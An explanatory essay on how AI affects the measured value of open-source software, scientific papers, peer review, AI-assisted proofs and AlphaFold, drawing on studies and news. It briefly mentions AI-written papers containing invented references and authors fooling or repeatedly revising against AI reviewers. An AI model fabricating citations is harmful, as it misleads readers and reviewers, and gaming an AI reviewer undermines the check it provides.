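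The 75% was three of the four engineers. The Decoder reports that three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained. Revenue had fallen so slowly that Wathan had got used to each new low. When he made a proper forecast over the holidays, he found that in about six months the company would be unable to pay its staff.

On his podcast, Wathan added that Tailwind was about three times as popular as when traffic to its documentation peaked. The results below assume that all his figures start from the same date, though he doesn't say so for revenue.

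| | At the peak of traffic | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Tailwind | 100 | 300 |
| Visits to the documentation | 100 | 60 |
| Revenue | 100 | 20 |
| Visits for each unit of use | 1 | 0.2 |
| Revenue for each visit | 1 | 0.33 |

The drop in visitors explains only part of the lost revenue, which would have fallen by 40% rather than 80% if visitors had kept buying at the old rate. Those who still came spent a third as much as before, probably because an AI model can now write a menu or a form itself. One commenter on GitHub called the company's product exactly the kind of thing that is easiest to automate. Lifetime licences added to the problem because customers paid only once, so the company needed new buyers every month. It might eventually have run short of them even without AI. Wathan's explanation is plausible, but nobody has compared Tailwind with a similar business that AI didn't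 affect.

The tripling of use is also uncertain if it is based on downloads. Many projects download their libraries again each time their automated tests run, so downloads can triple without the number of users tripling.

### What happened next

Sponsors came forward within days, among them the online shop Gumroad. Tailwind Labs also started a new product, ui.sh, which the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us describes as "swimming downstream with AI". On 9 September 2026, Wathan announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (2026) that the e-commerce company Shopify was taking over the business. Tailwind stays free under the same permissive licence and its team will keep maintaining it, but the paid products are closed to new customers. By the time of the announcement, programmers and their machines were installing Tailwind more than 110 million times a week.

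Front-End Fire's *Tailwind Has a New Home* (2026) called the deal good news for everyone and described it as one of a run of open-source "acquihires", in which a company buys a business mainly for its staff. Tailwind's users have seen no obvious harm, though three engineers lost their jobs.

While Tailwind Labs earned its income from licences, its output in economic statistics fell with its sales, even as more people used the library. From now on, statisticians should record the team's pay as part of Shopify's investment in software. If Shopify pays the team well, Tailwind's recorded value could rise with no change to the code.

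### A model of who builds and who shares

One company's troubles are weak evidence about open source in general. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) built an economic model to work out what would happen if many projects lost contact with their users in this way. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI agent what software you want and letting it choose and combine the parts, often without looking at the code.

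Each user in the model picks the package with the best combination of quality and fit with their needs. The user then decides whether to work with it directly, reading its documentation and perhaps reporting bugs, or to have an AI agent use it for them.

Developers also make two decisions. They first decide whether to build something, and must do the work before they know how good it will be. Once they know, they decide whether to release it, which means packaging, documenting and maintaining it. They release it only if the reward from its users is worth that extra work. The reward can be money, reputation or a better job.

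The benefit to users is:

> User benefit = average quality × ease of use × (number of packages)^(1/σ)

- Average quality gives good packages extra weight, because more people choose them.
- Ease of use is set at 1 when nobody has AI, and rises as AI makes any given package easier to work with.
- The number of packages matters because people's needs differ, and with more packages to choose from they can find a closer match.
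- σ (sigma) measures how easily one package can replace another. When σ is high, packages are much alike and an extra one adds little.

Suppose AI makes packages 20% easier to use, half of them disappear, and average quality stays the same. If σ is 3, the benefit to users becomes 1.2 × 0.5^(1/3) = 0.95 of what it was, a fall of about 5%. If σ is 1.5, so that packages are harder to replace, it becomes 1.2 × 0.5^(1/1.5) = 0.76, a fall of about 24%.

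How many people use AI depends on how well it works:

> Share of users who go through AI = ζ^θ ÷ (1 + ζ^θ)

Here ζ (zeta) is how productive a package is when used through AI compared with direct use, and θ (theta) is how readily people switch between the two. If AI is as good as direct use, half of users choose it. If AI is a third better and θ is 3, 70% choose it.

Koren and colleagues then assume that only direct users bring developers any reward. If 70% of users go through AI, the average reward per user falls by 70%, and the number of released packages falls by the same proportion. The loss also compounds, because developers build new software from existing packages and have fewer to build with.

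### What the authors' numbers imply

Koren and colleagues set σ at about 1.5. Nobody has measured it for open source, so they take the value from a study of how the selection of video games affected console sales. They think software packages are harder to replace than games, in which case the true σ is lower and losing packages does more harm. They set θ at 3 or 4, based on the experiments by Peng and by Cui described earlier, and assume that existing software contributes a third of what goes into making new software. They estimate the spread of quality from how unevenly GitHub users award stars to projects.

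They also examine a case in which only professional developers use AI and everyone else still deals with projects directly. With θ at 3 and an AI share of 70%, their formulas give these changes:

| | AI users bring no reward | Only professional developers use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | −74% | +16% |
| Packages released | −70% | No change |
| Average quality | −5% | +5% |
| Ease of use for users | +49% | No change |
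| User benefit | −36% | +5% |

If only professionals use AI, building software gets cheaper and developers still earn as much from each user. They start more projects, but those projects compete for the same users, so a smaller share is worth releasing. Open source gets better, while the number of available packages stays the same. Koren and colleagues see this as the short run, before ordinary users also turn to AI.

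The 36% loss depends heavily on the assumption that θ is larger than σ, meaning that people switch between AI and direct use more readily than between packages. If the two were equal, there would be no loss, because AI's convenience would offset the missing packages. The assumption is sensible, since both ways of using a package deliver the same software. But the value of σ comes from video games and that of θ from trials of early coding assistants, so the size of the loss is mostly illustrative.

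The model also compares two long-run situations but doesn't include the time it takes to get from one to the other. Code remains available after its maintainer loses interest, so users may notice only years later, when something the code depends on changes or someone finds a security flaw.

### How much reward has to survive

AI makes software cheaper to build, so developers can accept a smaller reward. Koren and colleagues calculate that with 70% of users on AI, the cost of building falls by about 12%, and the reward per user can fall by only 11% before developers start fewer projects. Each AI user would therefore have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. If AI users bring in nothing, at least 84% of the reward has to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company licences.

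But that target protects the number of projects developers start, which isn't what users care about. By the same formulas, users benefit as much as before even if the reward per user falls by 45%, because easier use makes up for having many fewer packages. If the goal is to maintain that benefit instead, the 84% becomes about 35%.

The paper's title is therefore too strong. Its claim that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption" applies only where developers' rewards depend entirely on direct users.

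### How many projects are like Tailwind?

In a published reply, *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, a developer doubts that many projects depend on contact with their users. This doubt is reasonable. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work. A company that pays programmers to improve Linux because it runs on Linux loses nothing when fewer people read the documentation. Many other projects, like jsdom, have hardly any income to lose. Koren and colleagues don't count how many projects earned money the way Tailwind did.

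The model also includes rewards other than money. A volunteer who hopes for recognition or a job offer may lose out if an agent picks the package and the agent's user never learns its name. Sponsorship can also depend on visitors. In *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, a thread on the forum of the web framework Django, one contributor worried that a fall in visits would greatly weaken the project's pitch to sponsors, who want people to see their names. Some of the income that looks safe in the model may therefore be at risk.

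So far there is little sign of developers giving up. The security company Socket tracks new packages on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, excluding those with fewer than 100 downloads a week. It credits AI tools with driving the creation of open-source packages since January 2026. Neither case in the model predicts more released packages. A package can easily reach 100 weekly downloads because so many downloads are automatic, and the people publishing these packages may not stay to maintain them. But Koren and colleagues may also have left out the fact that AI can make a package easier to release and maintain.

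### Cheaper maintenance

The model keeps the cost of releasing and maintaining a package fixed. Under its formulas, if AI halved that cost, the loss to users would be 17% instead of 36%. If AI cut the cost by 70%, the same percentage by which the reward per user falls, the loss would disappear.

Some maintainers do report that AI saves them a lot of time. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes a 15-year-old plugin for the publishing software WordPress. Balter had nearly stopped working on it, with seven commits in all of 2023, because catching up had become more work than ignoring it. AI agents took over the chores, and he says that reviewing now takes minutes instead of evenings, although he still reads every change. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) also finds that AI is speeding maintainers up.

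AI's effect on maintainers depends heavily on who controls it. Balter uses his agents for work he has been putting off, while curl's team has to deal with whatever other people's agents find. Bleasel notes that a growing number of maintainers have stopped accepting pull requests altogether, which protects their time but removes one way for users and maintainers to meet.

Cutting the time maintenance takes would have helped Tailwind Labs less than it would help a volunteer. A volunteer who needs only half as many evenings can carry on without income, but a company has to pay salaries.

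What a project sells also matters. Bleasel argues that the value was never in the code, because anyone could always copy it for free. He lists other reasons to choose an open-source project, including its community, the people who understand the problem and a hosted version, so users don't have to run the software themselves. An AI agent can write a substitute for Tailwind's page components in a minute, but it can't so easily replace a service that keeps a customer's database running overnight.

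### Who could pay instead

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify" scheme, in which AI companies would share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often their agents used each package. The agents already identify the packages they load, so counting them would add little expense. At Tailwind's 110 million installs a week, a hundredth of a cent per install would bring in about $570,000 a year, enough to pay a few engineers.

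Getting anyone to agree to pay would be harder. Tailwind's licence lets AI companies use it for free, and a company that paid voluntarily would have higher costs than its rivals. Paying per install would also encourage people to fake installs, which is easy, and would reward packages that AI models use by default. Usage isn't a good measure of need, because a small, widely used package that has worked without changes for years may need no money.

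Firms that depend on a library can pay for it themselves, as Shopify has done. The vendor Vercel did something similar when it bought the makers of Nuxt, another web framework. Gooding reports that Vercel then made Nuxt's paid components free and welcomed AI readers to the documentation, which it could do because Nuxt no longer depended on sales. But most firms would rather let somebody else pay, as the curl project found in July.

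According to InfoQ (2026), Koren expects popular libraries to keep finding sponsors and small projects to suffer more. Tailwind fits the first prediction well. Koren argues that the harm to small projects is more worrying because many successful projects, including Linux, began with one person solving their own problem. But such a person wasn't counting on visitors for income, and AI has made it much easier to start.

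### Questions that nobody asks in public

Other free resources besides open-source projects also depend on visitors. On Stack Overflow, programmers publicly answer each other's questions for free. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that ChatGPT reduced activity there by about 25% within six months. The study compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, so it is much better evidence that AI caused a decline than Tailwind's falling traffic is. Koren and colleagues add that Stack Overflow's traffic has continued to drop sharply since then, and that people ask fewer public questions about Tailwind even as its downloads rise.

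Wikipedia's traffic has fallen more slowly. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, reported that human page views over the previous few months had been about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It had first improved its detection of bots, some of which had been counted as people. The foundation blamed AI and social media, particularly search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text. It had no comparison group like del Rio-Chanona's, so AI's share of the 8% is unknown. The foundation worried that fewer visitors would mean fewer volunteers and donors, a concern similar to Wathan's.

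No measure of time saved includes the harm from a lost visit. Suppose a programmer gets an answer from a chatbot in one minute instead of waiting half an hour for one on Stack Overflow. A survey or trial would count 29 minutes saved. But suppose 200 people would later have found the public answer and saved five minutes each. Together they lose 1,000 minutes, and neither the programmer nor the chatbot's maker has any reason to take that loss into account.

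If those 200 people can also ask a chatbot, most of them lose nothing. People lose the most when the chatbot can't answer their question, perhaps because the software is new or the fault is rare, since that is when they most need an answer that someone has already written down.

When someone gets a page component from an AI model instead of paying Tailwind Labs $299, the company loses that income but the customer keeps the money, so the two cancel out in a total for society. Society does lose the work that the company would have done for Tailwind's other users with the $299, and the engineers who would have done it no longer worked there.

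## Counting scientific papers when AI helps to write them

Research papers, like answers on Stack Overflow, mostly benefit people who don't pay the authors. Even when a journal charges for access, the authors usually get none of the money. Universities and funders still have to decide whom to hire and what to support, so they count a scientist's papers and the citations to them (references in later papers). These counts roughly measure how much research the scientist has finished and how much other scientists have used it.

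Both measures had problems long before AI. In *Peer Review Week at JEB*, Cook and Reuter (2026), who edit the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, complain that a "publish or perish" culture still rewards quantity, although many institutions have signed DORA, a declaration on assessing research more sensibly. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) notes that people in computational biology customarily become authors just for providing samples or funding. But he thinks papers used to be a reliable, if imperfect, sign of contribution, and stopped being one when producing a serious-looking article came to require almost no effort.

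Suppose a scientist has eight findings to report, which would save other scientists 500, 300, 180, 120, 90, 60, 40 and 30 hours of work. The scientist writes a paper only if it would save others more time than it takes to write. AI cuts the time needed to write a paper from 100 hours to 25.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4 | 8 |
| Hours saved for others | 1,100 | 1,320 |
| Hours saved per paper | 275 | 165 |
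| Hours spent writing | 400 | 200 |
| Net benefit in hours | 700 | 1,120 |

The number of papers doubles, but their total value to other scientists rises by only 20%. The net benefit grows by 420 hours, and 300 of those come from writing the original four papers faster, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

### More preprints per author

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much more scientists publish once they start writing with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online without waiting for journal review) from three archives, covering January 2018 to June 2024.

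To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then compared the two versions to see which words AI used more often. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 9% of AI sentences, and in 5% of the sentences in a new collection of abstracts, AI probably wrote about half of the sentences in that collection, because (5 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.5. The researchers combined many words to estimate the share of AI-modified sentences in each abstract. They classed a paper as AI-assisted if the share was above 10%, a level that became much more common after ChatGPT's release. An abstract has only a few sentences, so the estimate for any one paper is rough.

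They then followed 505,350 authors who had each posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. They used difference-in-differences to compare authors before and after their first AI-assisted paper with authors who had none. They left out papers in the main AI fields, which were growing fast for other reasons.

| Archive | Main fields | Rise in preprints per author | Rise for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions |
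|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% | 88.9% |

Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained less, from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute this to AI helping most when English is a second language. That is plausible, though names are an imperfect guide to someone's native language. The help is valuable even when it doesn't lead to more papers, because it can save a biologist in Seoul, for example, weeks of work on English grammar.

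The overall rises are probably less reliable than the difference between the groups. According to the supplement by Kusumegi and colleagues, the comparison group is authors with no detected AI use by June 2024. Someone who posts nothing after 2022 can't be detected as an AI user, so people who stopped publishing end up in that group.

Suppose AI has no effect on output, and 100 scientists each post two papers a year. Then 40 start using AI, 40 continue without it, and 20 leave research. Those who stay still post two papers a year. If a study counts the 20 who left as non-users, the 60 non-users average 1.33 papers, so AI appears to have raised its users' output by 50%.

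The researchers acknowledge that when authors adopt AI may depend on how productive they are. They report that the rise still appeared in many alternative analyses, though its size varied. Authors who heavily edit AI's text escape detection and count as non-users, which creates a bias in the other direction. The gain was larger for authors writing in a second language. People leaving research wouldn't obviously cause that pattern, so it is better evidence that AI increased output.

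The measure also counts each paper once for every author. If two scientists each write two papers a year and start adding each other's names to them, both will appear twice as productive.

### What good prose used to show

Editors and reviewers have often treated good writing as a sign of careful research. To test whether it still is, Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract:

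> Writing complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

An abstract that averages 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34. One that averages 25 words and 2 syllables scores about −12, and the higher score means more complex writing. The researchers measured a paper's quality by whether a journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

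Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published when their authors wrote without AI, but less likely when they used it. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

They conclude that AI's complex language often disguises weak research. But reviewers gave these papers lower scores, so the language can't have hidden the weaknesses very well. Complexity may also partly reflect how much of the writing an author left to AI, and authors who leave nearly all of it may be less careful in other ways. An editor who knew which papers were AI-assisted could still learn something from the prose, but for an editor who doesn't know, the two patterns point to opposite conclusions.

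AI affects citations too. After authors started using it, they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. This could mean that AI helps authors find relevant work they would otherwise have missed, or that they cite work they haven't read. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the researchers counted only references they could confirm were real and are studying invented ones separately.

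All these results come from the period before mid-2024. Later models write far better, and they can also do much more of the research.

### More papers on fewer topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues examine AI mainly as a research tool, for example to diagnose skin cancer from images. They used a language model to find AI-based research among 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%. Most of this period predates ChatGPT, and many of the identified papers use older machine-learning methods.

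Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research leaders after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't.

Successful scientists may be more likely to use AI. Imagine 1,000 scientists, of whom 100 work in well-funded labs and publish ten papers a year each, while the other 900 publish two each. Suppose AI doesn't change anyone's output, but the well-funded labs can more easily afford it.

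| | Well-funded labs | Other labs | Average papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 60 | 36 | 7.0 |
| Non-users | 40 | 864 | 2.4 |

AI users publish about three times as many papers as non-users, although AI hasn't helped them write a single one.

Counting can produce a similar result without any difference in funding. If one AI paper makes someone an AI user, people who publish more have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of at least one AI paper, compared with 3% for someone with four papers.

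Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, and they take this as evidence that AI itself contributed. The check should remove some of the bias, but scientists who start out alike can later differ greatly in funding or ambition. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Kusumegi's estimates, which come from comparing authors with their own earlier output, are much smaller than Hao's threefold difference. But they concern a different use of AI, so they don't show how much of Hao's result comes from selection.

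To measure the breadth of research, Hao and colleagues turned the title and abstract of each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. They took samples of AI papers and of other papers, found the centre of each sample, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

> Knowledge extent = largest distance between any paper in the sample and the sample's centre

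The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that more people were working on similar problems without engaging with each other's work. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds". AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and they found little sign that funding priorities or a topic's earlier impact explained this concentration.

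Their abstract goes too far in saying that using AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". They compared AI papers with other papers, not science as a whole with what it would have been without AI. If the other 99% of papers cover as many topics as before, science needn't have become narrower. Papers that share a method also share some words, such as "neural network", and this alone could bring them closer together in the researchers' space.

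Breadth is still a concern, because what is best for each scientist can be bad for science as a whole. Suppose ten scientists each work on a different topic and write one paper a year. AI triples a scientist's output, but only on the three topics with plenty of data. The first paper on a topic is worth 10 points and each later one adds less, with *n* papers worth 10 × √*n* in total.

| | Papers | Topics | Total value |
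|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Three scientists use AI on their own topics | 16 | 10 | 122 |
| All ten move to the three topics with data | 30 | 3 | 95 |

Science benefits most if the other seven scientists stay where they are. But a university that counts papers will reward each of them for moving, and if they all do, science ends up with three times as many papers as without AI, but less value. This result depends on how much less each extra paper is worth than the one before. Hao and colleagues point out that overlapping work can help with replication and make answers more solid, so the thirtieth paper might be worth more than in this example.

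Hao's and Kusumegi's figures on breadth don't necessarily conflict. A scientist may read more widely with a chatbot's help and still choose a crowded topic. Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said that AI encouraged safer projects.

### The reviewers' hours

Most journals and conferences ask other experts to review a paper before accepting it. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, writes that reviewers are almost never paid, and that many are graduate students or early in their careers.

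In the example of the eight findings, suppose three reviewers each spend five hours on every paper. The least valuable paper saves other scientists 30 hours and takes 25 to write, so the 15 hours of review turn a net gain of 5 hours into a net loss of 10. The four extra papers together save 220 hours and take 100 to write and 60 to review, for a net gain of 60. If a journal rejects all four and the author sends them to another, a second round of reviews takes another 60 hours and reduces that gain to zero.

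Submissions to journals have risen sharply in 2026. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals use, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were 33% higher than a year earlier. For every 100 papers they accept, editors now reject 249 without sending them to reviewers, up from 169 in 2022. This saves reviewers' time but takes more of the editors'. It may also increase submissions, because authors usually send rejected papers to another journal.

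Some journals still can't find enough reviewers. One rejected a paper by Turner and his co-authors without reading it, saying it had received more submissions than it could review. Turner had reviewed 13 papers for another journal in six months.

A conference can respond to more submissions by recruiting more reviewers. Verma reports that submissions to the AI conference AAAI roughly doubled to nearly 29,000 for its 2026 meeting, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000 members. The number of papers per member therefore fell by about a third. The total reviewing effort may still have risen, and a committee that grows this fast probably has to take on less experienced reviewers.

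arXiv depends on volunteer moderators, who check papers before they appear but don't review them in full. Its monthly submissions took eight years to double from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and only two more to reach 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, adds that the latest month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. According to 闻乐 (2026), submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years. arXiv's staff complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, where authors slice one piece of research into several.

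arXiv now has two new rules:

- **Unchecked AI text.** Since July 2026, authors have risked a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of it, such as references to papers that don't exist or an instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers, as CERN Courier (2026) reports.
- **A monthly limit.** Since 1 October 2026, nobody has been able to submit more than two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit.

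The monthly limit gives prolific authors a reason to submit their best work, as the effort of writing used to. It doesn't discourage someone who writes two bad papers a month, and teams may be able to avoid it by taking turns to submit. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv works out what is reasonable for authors with advanced AI tools.

AI could also write the reviews. AAAI added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review in 2026. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI's reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, even though they had picked unusually good human reviews. They also describe two smaller comparisons. On 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, humans raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.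 On 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors who didn't know who had written each review preferred AI's on five of seven criteria.

An AI that reviews an honest paper well may still be fooled by authors who try to deceive it. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports on this weakness. Authors can also run an AI reviewer themselves and keep revising until it approves. This improves the paper if the changes fix real mistakes, but if they only make it sound more convincing, the review will become as poor a sign of quality as the prose.

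### A five-page paper that counts as one

Mathematics provides the clearest example of how poorly paper counts measure value. In December 2026 Anthropic published a paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The paper was five pages long, according to the Russian report *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"; Antipov, 2026).

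The problem is about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. When a globe spins, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Lengths and angles in a Hilbert space behave much as they do in ordinary geometry. The subspace has to be closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences, and it can't be just the zero point or the whole space. Claude's paper constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no.

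The paper claiming a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem adds one to a count of papers, just as one part of a study split across several papers would. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that two preprints from 2023, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, had claimed the opposite answer. All three papers count equally, though only one gives the right answer.

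Weighting papers by length would be no better. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he hadn't yet released a formal paper. Many people considered the hypothesis the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, but the proof had not yet added anything to a count of papers. Weighted by length, it would count 50,000 times as much as the solution to the invariant subspace problem.

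### Checking a proof by computer

Experts can take months to check a difficult proof, and an error may go unnoticed for years. Both of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and every step of an argument precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

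People then have much less to check themselves. They have to trust the kernel, and they have to make sure that the formal theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the problem, since the kernel would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

Within days of the release of the paper on the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from the published files, and three independently written kernels accepted it. It also traced the theorem back through its definitions to confirm that it concerned Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians had already found similar operators on a broader class of spaces in the 1980s. As a further test, it removed the requirement that the subspace be closed. This makes the theorem false, and the proof failed as it should have.

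This kind of checking could relieve reviewers of some of their hardest work as AI produces more proofs. Suppose a reviewer needs 60 hours to check the steps of a proof and five to judge whether the result is interesting. If a computer checks the steps and the reviewer spends two hours on the formal statement, the total falls from 65 hours to seven. But if AI then helps people submit ten times as many proofs, reviewers will need 70 hours for every 65 they spent before, and they will spend 50 of those 70 judging whether the results are interesting.

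A kernel doesn't help with that decision. Someone could use Lean to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 1 = 3 and so on for a million theorems, and every proof would pass. Mathematicians value a theorem for other reasons, such as the questions it settles, the methods that others can reuse and what it helps them understand. An explanation can therefore be valuable even after a computer has confirmed the result. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step account of Claude's construction, which adds one to the count of papers. It doesn't make the proof more certain, but it may help people use the proof's ideas.

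The other substitutes for a price don't work well here either. Anthropic gave the proof away, so it has no sale price. The cost of the computing and the researchers' time would be the same if the theorem were unimportant. Nobody can say how many hours AI saved, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without solving it. Citations will give some idea of how much others use the result, but only after several years, and they will partly depend on how many people work in the field.

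Some of the benefit will come from work that people no longer do. Mathematicians can stop trying to prove that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, and spend those years on something else. If they would have published partial results along the way, solving the problem will lower the count of papers.

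## AlphaFold: valuing a free research tool

A count of papers also leaves out the free tools and data that other scientists' papers depend on. One of the best known is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts protein structures. It clearly helps biologists, but the largest estimates of its value are based on the cost of hundreds of millions of experiments that nobody would have run.

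A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape, or structure, that largely determines what it does. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the structure is much harder and can take years. They have to get cells to make the protein, purify it, and then usually either crystallise it and measure how the crystals scatter X-rays, or freeze it and image it with an electron microscope. AlphaFold predicts the structure from the order of the amino acids in minutes, and its second version came close to the accuracy of experiments in a blind test in 2020. Since July 2021, Google DeepMind and the publicly funded European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) have shared the predictions through a free database. More than three million people have used it, according to the institute's parent organisation, EMBL.

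### A $24 trillion database

Google DeepMind says the database has potentially saved "hundreds of millions of years in research time". The company's head, Demis Hassabis, has compared it to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", the University of Cambridge reports. Five years of a student's time for each of 200 million structures comes to a billion years. Google DeepMind puts the money saved at only "millions of dollars", which is inconsistent with the time saved, since even $900 million for 200 million years would value a year of research at $4.50.

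The managers of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, do a similar calculation in dollars. In RCSB PDB's *Impact*, they estimate that replacing the archive would cost more than $20 billion, assuming $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. Scientists did at least choose to run those experiments. For AlphaFold, the same calculation uses the number of predictions in EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*:

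> 241,070,489 structures × $100,000 = $24.1 trillion

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) puts the cost of a single structure at $100,000 to $300,000. At $300,000 each, the total would be $72 trillion.

Hardly any of these experiments would have happened. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) count 61,638 protein structures that scientists deposited in the Protein Data Bank between the start of 2017 and March 2024, excluding near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins, or about 8,500 a year. At that rate, scientists would need 28,000 years to determine all the structures in AlphaFold's database by experiment.

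| What someone would have to replace | Structures | Cost at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction in AlphaFold's database | 241 million | $24.1 trillion |
| Predictions that EMBL-EBI deleted in one update | 39.3 million | $3.9 trillion |
| Every experimental structure in the Protein Data Bank | More than 200,000 | More than $20 billion |
| One year's experimental structures | 8,500 | $850 million |

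The last row is roughly the most that AlphaFold could have saved in a year by making experiments unnecessary. The actual saving of this kind seems close to zero, because Hill and Stein find that scientists still solve structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before.

EMBL-EBI deleted the 39.3 million predictions because the protein catalogue it follows had retired those entries. In the same update it added 65.7 million new ones. Valuing predictions at replacement cost gives hard-to-believe figures for both changes: a loss of $3.9 trillion from the deletions and a gain of $6.6 trillion from the additions.

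Even when someone wanted a particular structure, the realistic alternative to AlphaFold was often no structure at all, or a cheap computer model based on a similar protein, rather than an experiment. In the Protein Structure Initiative, a large American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins led to a deposited structure. Hill and Stein report that about 40% of the 570,000 proteins in a catalogue of the most important ones already had a close relative with a known structure.

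Anyone rebuilding the database today would run AlphaFold's public code again. If each prediction took ten minutes of computing at $1 an hour, that would cost about $40 million. As with software, replacement cost depends heavily on the tools available when the work is redone.

A predicted structure can also be less accurate or less useful than a measured one. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a protein, and the scores are often low for floppy regions and for proteins with few known relatives. Even parts with high scores can be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. The predictions usually show a protein in its default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a drug attached. Experimenters can study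 the protein in that state. A newer version, AlphaFold 3, predicts such combinations, but researchers still need experiments to confirm its predictions.

Replacement cost can also miss benefits. Hill and Stein describe the work of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to propose that three sperm proteins, including Tmem81, join together to recognise Bouncer, which they then tested experimentally. Before that, nobody had much reason to spend $100,000 on determining the structure of Tmem81, so AlphaFold probably did not save an experiment. It did contribute to a discovery, and the value of that discovery is unrelated to the $100,000.

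### Did the predictions lead to more experiments?

Google DeepMind supported an evaluation of AlphaFold 2 by the Innovation Growth Lab, which says it kept full control of the method, analysis and report. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, examined 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They traced AlphaFold's influence through citations to its three main papers. They compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with other structural biology researchers, and with researchers who built on other recent advances, with and without AI.

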